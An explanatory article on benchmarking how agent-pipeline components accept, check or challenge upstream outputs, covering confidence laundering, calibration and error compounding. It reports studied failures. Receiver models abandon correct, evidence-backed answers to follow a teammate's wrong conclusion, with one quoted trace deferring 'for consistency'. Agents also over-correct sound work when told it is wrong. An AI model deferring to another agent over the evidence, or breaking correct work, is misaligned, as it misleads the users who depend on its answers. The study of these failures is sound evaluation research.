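# Measuring handoff reliability in agent pipelines: false acceptance, recovery, clarification and error amplification

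## What a handoff is and what the measures count

Many AI systems now run as pipelines, in which several components work in sequence and each builds on the previous one's output. The components are mostly language models, which are programs that generate text, and the tools they call, such as search engines and databases. A language model that picks its own actions and calls tools is called an agent, so these systems are called agent pipelines. A handoff occurs when one component passes an intermediate result to another that will act on it. Handoff reliability is how well the receiving component chooses whether to accept, check, redo or ask about that result. The choice matters most when the result is wrong, or when the component that produced it nearly chose a different one.

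The usual score for an agent pipeline is the share of final answers that are correct. This score doesn't show whether a correct answer came from a chain with no mistakes or from one in which a later component corrected an earlier mistake.

### A search pipeline

Suppose a user asks for the birth country of the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight*, an example question from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One component turns the question into a search query, and a search engine returns passages from the web. Another component drafts an answer from the passages, and a checker inspects the draft before the user sees it. An artifact is what one component passes to the next. Here the artifacts are the query, the passages and the draft, but elsewhere an artifact may be a plan, a tool call or a single field in a form. The component that gets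 the artifact is the receiver, and whatever produced it is upstream. Most components play both roles. The drafting component, for example, receives the passages and is upstream of the checker.

The soundtrack has two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the passage that reaches the drafting component names only Zimmer and gives his birthplace as Germany, it leads directly to the answer "Germany", and nothing in it shows that someone else shared the credit. The drafting component can accept the passage and write its answer. Shi and colleagues also list five alternatives to continuing. The component can verify (look up the film's credits), retry (search again, perhaps with a different query), clarify (ask the user which composer the question is about), abstain (decline to answer) or reroute (pass the question to another component, such as one with access to a film database). All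 five are recovery actions, and a receiver that takes any of them challenges the artifact.

Only an outside standard, such as an answer key, the result of running a piece of code, or a human annotator's label, can determine whether the artifact deserved the challenge. An artifact is faulty if it is wrong by that standard and sound if it is right, regardless of whether the receiver suspected it. The draft above is sound if the answer key lists "Germany" but faulty if the key requires both composers. The choice of standard therefore affects every rate computed from these labels.

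### The 2026 proposal

In a June 2026 position paper with a supporting experiment, Shi and colleagues describe a problem with interfaces that they call confidence laundering. A search engine needs one query string, so the component that writes the query must choose one, and any uncertainty between alternatives is not passed on. The receiver gets a well-formed object and tends to trust it more than the decision behind it warrants.

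They therefore argue that benchmarks should move from measuring final accuracy to measuring handoff reliability, and that measuring calibration or abstention is not enough. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. An upstream model can be 60% confident, be right 60% of the time, and still hand over a query without its confidence attached. It is then perfectly calibrated, but the receiver has no information about how confident it was.

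The paper names six measures but gives no formulas for them: false accept rate, recovery recall, clarification precision, retry success, error amplification depth and confidence-laundering reduction. Its experiment tests only how well a predictor can detect, after the handoff, that the upstream decision was uncertain. The results are reported as accuracy and AUROC (the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance).

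The definitions below are therefore working definitions. They fit the measures' names and, where possible, follow how other benchmarks already count, but several authors have chosen different denominators for some of the measures.

### The table of rates

Everything starts from two facts about each handoff: the state of the artifact and what the receiver did with it.

| | Receiver accepts | Receiver challenges |
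|---|---|---|
| **Faulty artifact** | False accept | Recovery action on a real fault; a repair may or may not follow |
| **Sound artifact** | Correct accept | False alarm; the artifact may survive it or break |

Most of the rates are then fractions of one row or one cell.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | Faulty artifacts that the receiver accepts | All faulty artifacts |
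| Recovery recall | Faulty artifacts that the receiver challenges | All faulty artifacts |
| Repair rate | Faulty artifacts that end up corrected | All faulty artifacts |
| False alarm rate | Sound artifacts that the receiver challenges | All sound artifacts |
| Breakage rate | False alarms that turn a sound artifact into a faulty one | All false alarms |
| Retry success | Retries on faulty artifacts that yield a sound one | All retries on faulty artifacts |
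| Clarification precision | Clarifying questions that were needed | All clarifying questions |
| Override rate | Items that the receiver gets wrong after reading the upstream message | Items that the receiver solves alone |

Measuring the override rate requires an extra run without the upstream message, to show what the receiver would have solved alone. Two further measures describe how errors spread. Cascade radius is the number of downstream stages that one fault corrupts, and it is the nearest countable measure to "error amplification depth". Error amplification is the growth of error through a system beyond a baseline, which must be stated for the term to have meaning. Confidence-laundering reduction is the vaguest of the six measures. One sensible reading is the drop in false accepts when the same artifacts arrive with a signal of doubt rather than without one.

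Recovery recall and the false accept rate share a denominator, and under the definitions above they carry the same information. Every faulty artifact meets either acceptance or a challenge, so the two numerators add up to all the faulty artifacts:

recovery recall = 1 − false accept rate.

If "recovery" only means not accepting a faulty handoff, the recovery rate is one minus the false acceptance rate, and a benchmark that reports both is reporting the same finding twice. Some papers define recovery more strictly, and then this no longer holds. *OrchestraBench* (2026), which plants faults in a chain of agents, counts a recovery when the final task succeeds after the fault, which is closer to a repair rate. A receiver that notices every fault but fixes none scores 100% on recovery recall and, if the unfixed faults make the task fail, zero on *OrchestraBench*'s recovery.

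Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, built 2,250 test states from failed runs of agents that operate desktop software. An agent takes over between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake, without being told that anything is wrong. None of the six agents tested, at any of the six takeover points, noticed the inherited error in more than 44.0% of cases. None completed the task in more than 25.5% of cases, even though one success in three tries was enough to count.

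Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found the same gap between noticing an error and fixing it when they examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Some agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but the response did not remove the corrupted state in any of those. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, with one instance per run. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes any run in which a repair saved the task. The 31% and the zero therefore describe only failed runs and are not estimates of recovery recall or repair rate.

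False alarms need their own row because a benchmark can easily count them as successes. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a rule-based checker that sits between agents and halts the workflow when a handoff violates a written contract. In the first version of the study, three of the six scoring programs gave full marks to any early halt. Elina later read all 94 halts by hand and found that 35 of them (37%) had stopped correct work. With those halts scored as failed work, the pipelines with the checker did worse than the unchecked ones in four of six workflows. The 37% is a share of halts, whereas the false alarm rate is a share of sound artifacts, and that rate can be tiny even when most alarms are false because sound artifacts usually far outnumber faulty ones.

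A false alarm that leaves the artifact intact wastes time. The breakage rate counts the more harmful false alarms, which end in a change that makes the artifact worse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) isolates this step with 365 agent tasks in which correct work is falsely called wrong. The alarm in these tasks comes from outside, while in a pipeline the receiver may raise it alone, but the agent then faces a similar choice between keeping the sound work and "correcting" it. The benchmark's term for damaging correct work in this way is destructive over-correction.

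Fault injection is the most common way to establish which artifacts are faulty. The experimenter plants a known error in the pipeline and observes what later stages do with it. This gives clean labels, but some planted faults never reach the receiver. Elina lists five reasons why a checker may report nothing: the benchmark never created the defect, an earlier halt kept the workflow from reaching the check, the producing agent repaired the planted error before passing it on, the rule checked the wrong field, or the handoff really was fine. The denominator of the false acceptance rate should include only faults that arrive at the receiver. An experimenter who counts every planted fault will record false accepts for errors that the receiver was never given.

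### Two receivers with the same accuracy

Take 1,000 artifacts, of which 200 are faulty and 800 sound, and give them to two receivers. The numbers are invented.

| | Receiver A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty artifacts challenged | 50 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Sound artifacts challenged | 40 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| Faulty artifacts repaired | 32 | 40 |
| Sound artifacts broken | 2 | 10 |
| Faulty artifacts left at the end | 200 − 32 + 2 = 170 | 200 − 40 + 10 = 170 |
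| **Final accuracy** | **83%** | **83%** |
| False accept rate | 75% | 50% |
| Recovery recall | 25% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 25% |
| Repair rate | 16% | 20% |
| Breakage rate | 5% | 5% |

Receivers A and B are indistinguishable by final accuracy, but A accepts three-quarters of the faulty handoffs and rarely issues a challenge. B catches half of the faulty handoffs and also challenges a quarter of the sound ones. In total, B issues 300 challenges to A's 90, and each challenge requires a tool call or someone's attention.

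The reason accuracy cannot separate them is that it depends only on repairs minus breakages. Write *f* for the share of artifacts that arrive faulty, *r* for the repair rate, *a* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the breakage rate. The share that is still faulty afterwards is

*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*ab*.

For A this gives 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.17, and for B it gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.17. The two are equal only because *f* = 0.2. If the upstream component improves so that only 5% of its artifacts are faulty, and the receivers' rates stay the same, receiver A leaves 4.4% faulty and receiver B leaves 5.2%, which is worse than having no receiver check. The rates may not stay the same, since the remaining faults may well be the harder ones. With 40% faulty on arrival, B leaves about one percentage point fewer faulty than A. Upstream models change often, and someone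 who picked a receiver on the 83% alone could not tell how such a change would affect the results.

The challenges can also be split by type. Suppose A's 90 challenges were 60 retries and 30 clarifying questions. Of the retries, 40 were for faulty artifacts and 24 of those produced a sound one, so retry success is 24/40, or 60%. The other 20 retries re-ran something that was already right. Including them in the denominator would give 24/60, or 40%, and would confuse whether retrying works with whether the receiver retries at the right time. Of the 30 questions, 10 concerned faulty artifacts and were needed, so clarification precision is 10/30, or 33%. Eight of those 10 led to a repair, which, added to the 24 successful retries, gives A's total of 32 repairs.

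Published benchmarks count clarification in at least three ways. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the closest precedent for the definition used here, defines precision as the number of relevant questions divided by all questions asked. It also measures recall, the share of blockers that the questions addressed, where a blocker is an obstacle for which a simulated colleague has the answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instead defines precision over whole runs, as the share of runs with at least one question in which the goal was underspecified. If an agent asks twenty questions in one underspecified task and nineteen are irrelevant, its precision is 5% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

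*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) counts checkpoints within a search task and uses separate rates for two outcomes that the word "needed" tends to blur together. The first rate is the share of asking checkpoints at which the agent asked the right question. The second is the share at which it asked the right question and then got past the checkpoint. For receiver A, if each question counts as its own checkpoint, these rates would be 10/30 and 8/30. The difference is small in this example but could be larger, since an agent can ask the right question and then fail to use the reply.

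### Fragile and faulty

The proposal to test whether receivers "over-trust fragile upstream decisions" is ambiguous. A decision is fragile if the upstream component nearly made a different one, and a fragile decision may be right or wrong.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which an upstream component assigns probabilities to three candidate queries, either 95%, 3% and 2% or 36%, 34% and 30%. If the interface passes on only the most likely query, the search engine receives the same string in both cases, even though only the near-tie is fragile. The probabilities don't establish whether that query is good, since a near-tie can still produce a good query and a component can put 95% on a bad one.

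In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured something close to how often one of the two properties occurs without the other, using financial exam and reporting questions. They put each question to GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, then asked it again with changes such as reordered answer options, paraphrased wording or added irrelevant text. An answer counted as consistent if it hardly changed across the variants, which meant a consistency score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

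| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent answers** | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| **Inconsistent answers** | 1,577 | 801 |

About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, against 6% of the consistent ones, so inconsistency is a real warning sign. But 60% of all the wrong answers were consistent, partly because nine in ten answers were consistent to begin with. In a benchmark made up of fragile artifacts, scoring that rewards every challenge would, at rates like these, reward a false alarm two times in three. In a benchmark made up of faulty artifacts, more than half would show no inconsistency for a fragility signal to detect. The exact proportions should not be generalized far, because the questions are all financial, the same question is counted up to ten times in different forms, and stability under rewording is only a proxy for a near-tie between alternatives.

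Detection methods are known to perform poorly on confident faults. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives, with the same meaning, in all 15 random samples. They tested semantic entropy, a score for how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary, on science questions with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. It separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This is expected, because the score measures disagreement between answers and self-consistent errors show none.

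Models that reason at length before answering may make this harder. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The paper reports the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to a problem match. Turning reasoning on raised that probability in all ten comparisons, from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a standard set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong on far fewer problems, so the net effect on voting schemes was small. But on the problems the models still get wrong, agreement is weaker evidence of soundness than it is with reasoning off.

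A receiver could accept an answer whenever repeated samples agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined such a rule and found that it admits many wrong answers. When GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered the hard graduate-level science questions in GPQA, 48% of the majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

A handoff benchmark therefore has to specify which property it conditions on. False accept rate, recovery recall and repair rate, as defined above, all condition on faulty artifacts. Shi and colleagues label their test cases by how much repeated answers vary, without an answer key, so they condition on fragile artifacts. Challenging a fragile artifact that turns out to be sound may be sensible if a check takes little effort and a mistake would do a lot of harm. It still counts as a false alarm in the table, and a benchmark that credits it needs weights for the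 effort of checking and the harm of errors.

### The compounding formula

So far there has been one handoff. For a chain, the usual starting point is a formula from elementary probability. If each of *n* stages succeeds with probability *p*, and the stages succeed or fail independently, the whole chain succeeds with probability

*pⁿ*.

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) gives the standard example, in which ten steps that are each 90% reliable have a combined reliability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The paper describes a company's workflow product and uses the figure to motivate it, but it states the assumptions plainly.

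Independence is the most doubted assumption. Elina uses the same formula for *n* handoffs but calls independence unrealistic, because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced. Morris and colleagues conclude that real rates can be worse than the formula predicts because of shared outages, or better because of retries and human fallback. For a given *p*, failures that cluster in the same runs make the chain more reliable. Suppose every stage succeeds in 90% of runs and every stage fails in the other 10%. Each stage is then 90% reliable, and the chain also succeeds 90% of the time, instead of the 35% the formula gives for ten stages. The chain can still do worse than predicted if *p* was measured on stages in isolation and they do worse inside a long run.

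*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states two further conditions, that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that no step corrects an earlier one. It reports that language models break the first and may break the second. The second matters most for handoffs, because if one faulty stage always makes the chain fail, the receivers have a repair rate of zero. The formula therefore leaves out everything in the table of rates that concerns recovery.

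*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the formula directly. Agents carry out segments of work through software interfaces, first singly and then in chains where later segments depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments on average, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty. It passed 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain has to pass the final check and the earlier checks that later work depends on, but not every intermediate check that the single segments had to pass. The rest is plausibly competence, but the result does not show how much each contributes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an established law. It adds that the pattern observed in practice is no less serious, because runs tend either to go fine or to fail badly,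 and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

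## Does the receiver learn that a decision was uncertain?

A receiver can respond to upstream uncertainty only if some sign of it arrives with the artifact. Shi and colleagues argue that standard interfaces discard that sign, and they ran a small experiment to measure how much of the lost information different attachments can restore.

### Two upstream states, one query

The argument uses the two sets of probabilities over candidate queries mentioned earlier, 95%, 3% and 2% against 36%, 34% and 30%. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

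*H*(π) = −Σ π(*y*) ln π(*y*),

where π(*y*) is the probability of candidate *y*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain, and for three candidates it can be at most ln 3, or about 1.10. The first state has an entropy of about 0.23 nats. The second also comes to about 1.10, so it is almost as uncertain as a choice among three can be.

An interface that forwards only the most likely candidate is a function Φ from probabilities to queries. Both states give the same query:

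Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = *q*₁.

Shi and colleagues call this interface collapse. Now let the receiver estimate the risk with any function *g* of the query. The input is the same in both cases, so the output is too:

*g*(Φ(π₁)) = *g*(Φ(π₂)).

However good *g* is, it gives the near-tie and the firm choice the same risk, which leaves room for confidence laundering.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a receiver that sees just the query. Many receivers also see the user's question. With the question and a copy of the upstream model, a receiver could generate twenty queries and discover the near-tie. The proof also doesn't establish how often fragile and firm decisions produce identical queries. If queries from fragile decisions tend to be vaguer, the wording gives some evidence of whether a decision was fragile, but only an experiment can establish how much.

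### The carrier experiment

Shi and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one source. They removed the supplied supporting passages, so the model had to write a search query, read the titles and snippets that a web-search service returned, and answer from those. They chose Qwen-1.5B, a very small model by current standards, because a stronger one might give stable answers to too many of the questions.

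They ran the process 20 times per question and grouped the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same answer fell into one cluster. If cluster *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *K* = 20 answers, its share is *pᵢ* = *nᵢ*/*K*, and the semantic entropy is

*H*ₛₑₘ = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Dividing by ln *K* puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. In their analysis of 600 questions, the researchers call a question highly uncertain if this normalized entropy is at least 0.5 and no cluster holds more than half of the answers. If the 20 answers split 12, 4, 2 and 2, the entropy is 1.09 nats, or 0.36 after normalization, so the question doesn't qualify. A split of 6, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 gives 1.71 nats, or 0.57 after normalization, so the question qualifies.

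The label describes the whole process, not any single handoff. Answers may vary because the query was a close call, the snippets conflicted, or the model read the same snippets differently from run to run.

A predictor then had to recover the label from what the upstream component handed over. It received the final answer in all four conditions. Three conditions added a carrier, the paper's term for anything that travels with an artifact and conveys doubt about it. The carriers were a single uncertainty score, a verbal description of the uncertainty, and a representation taken from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while generating text.

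| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and a hidden-state carrier | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The predictor ranked an uncertain case above a stable one about 87% of the time when it used the hidden-state carrier, and 62% of the time when it used only the answer. The second figure is still better than chance, so the answers contain a little information about how they were produced.

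The accuracy column is harder to interpret because it depends on the share of highly uncertain questions in the test set, which the paper doesn't give. By the definition above, 78% of the easy questions, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones are highly uncertain, with 200 questions in each group. Always guessing "uncertain" would therefore be right 79% of the time. If the test set has the same mix, the answer-only and single-score conditions do worse than that guess, the description in words matches it, and only the hidden states beat it. If the test set is balanced, the same guess would be right only half the time, and all four accuracies would look better. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so it is safer to rely on.

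The mean entropies reported for the medium and hard questions are also higher than their cluster counts allow. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of clusters, and the medium questions average 8.19 clusters, so their mean entropy can be at most ln 8.19, or 2.10 nats. The reported mean is 0.759 after division by ln *K*, which for *K* = 20 is 2.27 nats. Perhaps the researchers divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters instead. That would change which questions count as highly uncertain, since an even split between two answers would score 1.0 on that scale and only 0.23 on the scale the paper describes.

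A larger doubt is whether the comparison between the score and the hidden states supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that a single number discards too much information. The label is derived from semantic entropy, which is a single number. If the upstream component had sent that number as its score, the predictor could have reproduced the label almost perfectly, though computing it takes 20 runs per question. The upstream component could use less compute by running one of the paper's probes, which are small classifiers that predict the label from hidden states, and sending its output, which is also one number. The low AUROC of 0.667 therefore reflects the particular score used, whose origin the paper doesn't explain, and isn't evidence against scores in general. To show that a receiver needs the hidden-state vector, an experiment would have to ask for something one number can't express,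 such as which part of the decision was uncertain.

The predictor never had to act on what it recovered, so the experiment also gives no false accept rate or recovery recall. One chart in the paper comes closer, showing lower downstream overconfidence in several models when an uncertainty signal is present. The paper doesn't include the method used to measure that overconfidence, and its appendices describe only the Qwen experiment.

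The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a signal can pass one kind of test and fail another. A signal used for diagnosis mainly has to rank risky items above safe ones, and AUROC tests only this ranking. A signal that decides whether a system accepts or retries also needs a threshold that stays reliable.

### Calibrated confidence that separates nothing

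Calibration can be perfect on average while the confidence says nothing about which items are wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat calibration as one of twelve reliability metrics, alongside measures of consistency, robustness and safety. They sort tasks into bins by stated confidence and compute

1 − Σ (*n_b*/*N*) |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|,

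where *n_b* of the *N* tasks fall in bin *b*, *ȳ_b* is the share of those that the agent solved, and *c̄_b* is its mean confidence on them. A second metric, discrimination, is the AUROC of confidence for telling successes from failures. The third, based on the Brier score, is one minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It rewards both properties together.

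The paper's example is a code-reviewing agent that reports about 70% confidence in every review. An upstream component can do the same at a handoff. Suppose it hands over 1,000 queries, 700 sound and 300 faulty. It could report the same confidence for every query, or confidence that varies from query to query.

| | Constant confidence | Varied confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated on the 700 sound queries | 70% | 95% |
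| Stated on the 300 faulty queries | 70% | 30% |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier-based score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

When the confidence varies, a receiver that challenges every query below 50% has no false accepts and no false alarms. With constant confidence, it accepts all 300 faulty queries, and raising the threshold to 80% makes it challenge all 700 sound queries as well as the faulty ones. No threshold can separate faulty queries from sound ones when they all have the same confidence, but the calibration score still ranks the constant confidence first.

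Real agents show some of this pattern. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The results are published on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where one agent has 80.0% accuracy, a calibration score of 0.80 and an AUROC of only 0.54. Its Brier-based score is 0.81, but it would have scored about 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence on every task.

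All three confidence metrics describe how an agent assesses its own finished task, and none involves a receiver. Of the twelve metrics, fault robustness is the closest to a handoff measure. It divides accuracy with injected tool faults by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models score close to 1, but the injected faults are failures an agent can see, such as timeouts and error responses, unlike a faulty query that runs normally.

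Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole run. As with the compounding formula, the run's success rate depends on how the failures overlap. If two steps are each correctly rated at 90%, both can succeed in anywhere from 80% to 90% of runs, so a receiver that multiplies the scores to get 81% is right only if the failures are independent. In experiments with four models on runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

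### Good signals that go unused

Calibration and handoff reliability can also differ because the receiver ignores the confidence it is given. With the varied confidence from the table, all 300 faulty queries arrive marked 30%. A receiver that runs any query with valid syntax accepts all 300, so its false accept rate is 100%, although the upstream component's AUROC is still 1.00 and its Brier-based score is still 0.97. Anyone who evaluated only the confidence signal would report an excellent system.

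Language models do seem prone to this, though the evidence mostly concerns a model's use of its own confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but then act as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties are severe. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act (2026)* cites a result in which researchers could read from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, but the model failed to act on that information. Those values are at least as high as the best one in the carrier experiment, so recovering a signal from hidden states may be easier than getting a model to act on it.

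Models also make the opposite mistake of seeking help when they shouldn't. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering (2026)* tested whether models' decisions to consult an expert of stated accuracy follow the expected scores, and found that models sought help even when doing so was certain to lower their score. A receiver that did this would have a low false accept rate but many false alarms.

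Stated confidence from another agent helps only if the receiver uses it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate (2026)* studies systems in which several agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading each other's. It warns that agents may ignore confidence cues even when the scores are calibrated, so its method trains agents both to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence that others state. The need for the second kind of training is a good reason to measure receiver behaviour separately from calibration.

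### Estimating risk from the whole exchange

Earlier work on uncertainty propagation mostly tried to estimate how risky a run had become, rather than change what a receiver does. SAUP, first released in 2024, combines the uncertainty of an agent's steps, weighting each step according to its situation. UProp (2025) adds a term for how much information a decision shares with earlier ones. PropUQ-MAS (2026) extends the idea to several agents and treats an upstream error as contamination. In its model, a receiver that criticizes a message reduces the contamination, but for a given degree of acceptance, a riskier sender never lowers the estimated risk of the receiver's answer.

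Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drop that restriction. Their method, IE-Prop, learns two effects for each exchange, one that applies if the sender was right and one that applies if it was wrong. For a receiver with one sender, the estimated risk of error is

*r* = σ(*b* + (1 − *s*)δ₀ + *s*δ₁).

Here *s* is the sender's estimated risk, *b* is the evidence from the receiver's own uncertainty, δ₀ and δ₁ are the effects when the sender is correct and incorrect, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose *b* = −1, which alone gives a risk of 27%, with *s* = 0.3 and δ₀ = −0.5. If the receiver seems to have adopted the message, δ₁ might be 1.5, and the risk rises to 29%. If it seems to have caught and corrected an error, δ₁ might be −1, and the risk falls to 16%. In a chain, each receiver's estimated risk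 becomes *s* at the next stage.

The researchers tested this on four-agent systems built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics, medical and web-based questions. Adding the exchange raised the AUROC for predicting errors in the final answer by about 0.05 on average over an estimator that used only the receiver's task, role, output and uncertainty. It helped in 46 of 54 comparisons on the mathematics and medical questions and in all 12 on the web questions. In sequential systems, passing accumulated risk down the chain instead of each sender's local risk raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

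These gains are modest, and PropUQ-MAS did better in some settings with the largest model. When Ganguly and colleagues trained the estimator on two datasets and tested it on the third, the difference between the two methods was too uncertain to show which was better in seven of nine comparisons. δ₀ and δ₁ also may not mean what their definitions suggest. In a check with the true sender labels, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" improved the predictions slightly in one of the three architectures and substantially in another. Extra training aligned the effects with the labels but left the AUROC almost unchanged. The estimator had evidently learned useful patterns without cleanly distinguishing adopted errors from corrected ones.

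IE-Prop also can't help a receiver decide, because it needs the receiver's output before it can score the exchange. A later component or a person can use the scores to choose which finished runs to check again. Its success still matters here because the same upstream message can lead to different risks depending on how the receiver used it, and no measure of the sender's confidence can capture that.

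### Whether a plain score is enough

Hidden-state carriers may require access to a model's internals and some compatibility between the two components, which can rule them out when a pipeline combines closed models from different companies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also accept that scores and written explanations remain useful when the risk is simple, and that a receiver should often estimate the risk again for itself.

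The case for estimating again is stronger than their proof suggests, because even a perfect record of upstream uncertainty would miss many confident errors, such as the consistent wrong answers to the financial questions discussed earlier. A receiver that looks up the film's credits can catch a confident mistake about the composer. Each lookup takes a tool call, though, and a signal of doubt could help the receiver decide when to make one.

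Attaching a confidence score to an answer is easy, and designers of debate systems already do it. *Hear Both Sides (2026)* adds a score to each agent's prompt, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, and cites earlier work in which confidence-aware debate improved reasoning. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression (2025)* has agents attach scores from 0 to 100 and tells the other agents to pay special attention to those scores. Its control condition removes every mention of confidence from the prompt. A handoff benchmark could use the same design to count false accepts with and without the score.

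However, a confidence score helps the receiver only if it predicts correctness. In *More Debate, Same Evidence (2026)*, agents' stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.535 in the first round of debate and 0.606 in the second. Answers with confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

Even a well-sourced confidence score doesn't determine which recovery action to take. If a draft answer of "Germany" is marked 40%, the checker has reason to be careful but no way to decide whether to search again or ask the user which of two composers the question is about. A note that the film has two credited composers provides the information needed to decide, and writing it requires no access to hidden states.

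## When a wrong message overrides a correct answer

A receiver that already has the evidence for the right answer could catch an upstream mistake without a signal of doubt, by relying on the evidence and disregarding the message. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this, and its data come close to measuring the false accept rate.

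### The experiment

An upstream model writes a message with its reasoning and a draft answer to a question, and a receiver then gives the final answer. Gong and colleagues tested each question under four conditions. They varied whether the receiver had its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database, and whether it saw the upstream message or a neutral placeholder in the same position.

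The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. Questions from HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts spread over several passages, those from DROP require counting and similar reasoning about one passage, and those from BIRD require a database query in SQL. The upstream model was usually GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that got 13% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 61% of the BIRD questions wrong. The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, which makes 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark.

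The basic quantity is the message value:

message value = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it.

When GPT-4o-mini wrote BIRD queries without a description of the database, the message raised its accuracy from 4.7% to 31.3%, a message value of 26.7 percentage points. With the description, the message raised accuracy from 38.7% to 40.0%, a value of only 1.3 points. Evidence lowered the message value in all 25 combinations, which is unsurprising because a receiver that can find the answer itself gains less from a draft.

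Gong and colleagues measured the override rate only on questions the receiver could solve alone, meaning it answered correctly in at least two of three runs with evidence and no message. They required two correct runs because models can answer the same input differently from run to run. The message overrode the correct answer in 297 of 2,667 cases (11.1%). The highest rate was 32% (24 of 75), for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

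In an audit of 82 cases where a wrong message overrode a correct answer, all from HotpotQA and LBMusique, the receiver's final answer matched the upstream model's wrong answer 77 times (94%). In one case, the question was which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. Without a message, DeepSeek answered "Richter". After reading a message whose conclusion was "Wang", it wrote out both birthplaces and wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but still answered "Wang" to "follow the teammate's conclusion for consistency".

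Two annotators read 60 such reasoning traces from DeepSeek and Kimi and found that in nearly all of them, the receiver cited the relevant evidence before adopting the wrong answer. This makes it unlikely that the receiver missed the evidence, but the traces can't establish why it switched, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

### What makes the receiver switch

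Gong and colleagues tested whether receivers follow a message's conclusion by having another model rewrite messages to reach the opposite conclusion. On HotpotQA questions that the upstream model had answered correctly, the receiver's accuracy was 90.8% with no message, 96.0% with the original message and 57.0% with the corrupted version. On questions the upstream model had answered incorrectly, it was 57.4% with no message, 37.0% with the original message and 66.7% with a corrected version. Accuracy moved in the same directions in all 11 combinations tested.

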